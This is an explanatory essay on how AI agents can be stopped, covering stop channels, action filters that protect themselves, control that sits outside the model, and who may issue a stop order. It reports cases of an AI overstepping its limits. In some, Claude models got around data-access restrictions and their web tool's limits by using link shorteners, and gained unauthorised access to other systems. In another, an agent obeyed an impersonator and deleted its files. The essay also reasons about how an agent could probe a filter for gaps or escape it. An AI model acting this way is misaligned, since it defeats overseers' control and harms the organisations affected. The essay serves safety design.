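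An agent may also find a route that the designers overlooked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In some cases Claude worked around restrictions on access to data, and in others it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and none of its four categories of unintended action involves resisting a stop. But a filter whose model of the web tool left out shortened links would have let those requests through. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes the access itself instead of trying to list every way around the limits.

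A stop also depends on somebody noticing that it is needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic did not find one of these incidents, from January 2026, until August, because an earlier search had missed the relevant records. A perfect stop channel would have made no difference, since nobody knew there was anything to stop. Even if a stop command takes effect within a second, the agent keeps choosing its own actions until someone issues the command.

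### What a filter cannot change

Adding the channel to the state does not make the agent more willing to stop. If somebody removes the filter, or the agent manages to run a copy of itself on a server without one, it will act on whatever preferences it has. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent may give up some of its immediate goals to find a gap in the filter. A small gap that a cooperative agent would never come across is therefore more dangerous when the agent has a reason to look for it. Training an agent to accept being stopped and filtering its actions each offer some protection if the other fails.

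The agent must also be unable to tamper with the filter. One filter can protect itself, so there is no need for a second filter to protect the first and a third to protect the second. If the filter is working now and replaces every action that would disable it, the agent can't have disabled it by the next step, and the same argument applies at every later step. This argument requires the filter to be working at the start and its list of dangerous actions to be complete. The filter can still crash, or a person can switch it off, so the model has to include these events as disturbances.

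Perez explains why this is feasible for software agents. A language model can only request an action, such as sending an email, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. Operators can revoke the program's credentials or cut its connection no matter what the model writes. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. If the agent has permission to edit the program or manage its credentials, the separation between model and program no longer holds.

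### What a stop order must specify

Even an agent that is willing to stop and has a working stop channel needs to know who is authorised to use it. Perez cites an agent that obeyed a stranger because he had copied its owner's display name. It deleted its files, handed over its administrative rights and shut down at his request. The definition of c = 1 should therefore also require that unauthorised people can't use the channel.

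Perez argues that rules on stopping have to settle what can be halted and how, who may order it, what evidence justifies the order, whose knowledge counts, and when operation may resume. For the database, "stop the agent" is an incomplete order at M, because withdrawing the agent loses the data and rolling back saves them. The order has to specify the kind of stop and who will carry out the remaining steps. The person entitled to give the order may be unable to tell M from P, and so may have to rely on someone else's reading of the state.

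Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and only three of those provide for halting an AI system while it is running. None gives a full account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume.

The recipient of an order may lack the means to carry it out exactly. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Someone restarting a halted migration should likewise first check which state the database is in, since the queue may have overflowed while the agent was off, and whether the stop channel still works.
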